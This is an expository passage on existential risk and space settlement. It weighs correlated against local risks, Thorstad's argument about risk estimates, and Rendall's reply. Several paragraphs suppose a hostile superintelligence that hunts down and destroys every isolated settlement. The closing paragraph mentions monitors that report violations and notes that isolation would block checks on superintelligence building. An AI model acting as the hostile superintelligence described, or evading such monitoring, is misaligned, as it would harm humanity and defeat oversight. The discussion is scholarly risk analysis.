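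If every risk were local, humanity could achieve lasting survival by settling relatively few planets. With a 10% risk per century on each, it could have two planets in the tenth century, four in the hundredth and six in the thousandth. If it kept adding planets in this pattern, the total chance of losing them all at once would be only about 10% from the tenth century onwards. Correlated risks rule this out because adding planets does not reduce them.

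The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settling space would lower the risk enough to secure a long future. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, though most people would expect them to strengthen it.

In the simplest version of this reasoning, humanity faces the same risk r every century and can expect to survive (1 − r) / r more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would add one century whether r is 20% (from four to five) or 1% (from 99 to 100). If the risk were 20% this century but only 0.01% in every later one, humanity could expect 8,000 centuries, and removing this century's risk would add another 2,000. A very strong case for reducing risk now therefore depends on the risk falling sharply later, which Thorstad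 thinks unlikely. He sets aside the possibility that AI itself would cause that drop.

Rendall argued, in reply to Thorstad's doubts about settling space, that only a minority of isolated settlements would have to succeed. If each settlement had an independent 5% chance of surviving a hostile superintelligence, humanity's chance of surviving would be 40% with ten settlements and more than 99% with a hundred.

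Space settlements would all face the same superintelligence, so their chances of survival would not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it ignores isolated settlements and a 50% chance that it finds and destroys every one. Humanity's chance of surviving could then never exceed 50%, whether there were ten isolated settlements or ten thousand. More settlements would help if the superintelligence's searches sometimes failed, but not if its goals led it to search until it had found everyone.

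A small, isolated settlement's long future might also be worth much less than the future that Earth's population could have had. If a settlement of 10,000 people had a 1% chance of lasting a million centuries, its expected total years of life would be about a hundredth of what ten billion people on Earth live in one century. The settlement would have to grow to be worth more, and growth would make it easier to find.

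Isolation also conflicts with plans for keeping a large civilisation safe. Ord has long thought that settlements should share a constitution that forbids hostile acts, and Buck's monitors would have to receive instructions and report violations. A settlement that cut off contact to protect itself from hostile signals would also stop others from checking whether it was building a superintelligence. If it built a hostile one, other settlements might not find out until its machines arrived.
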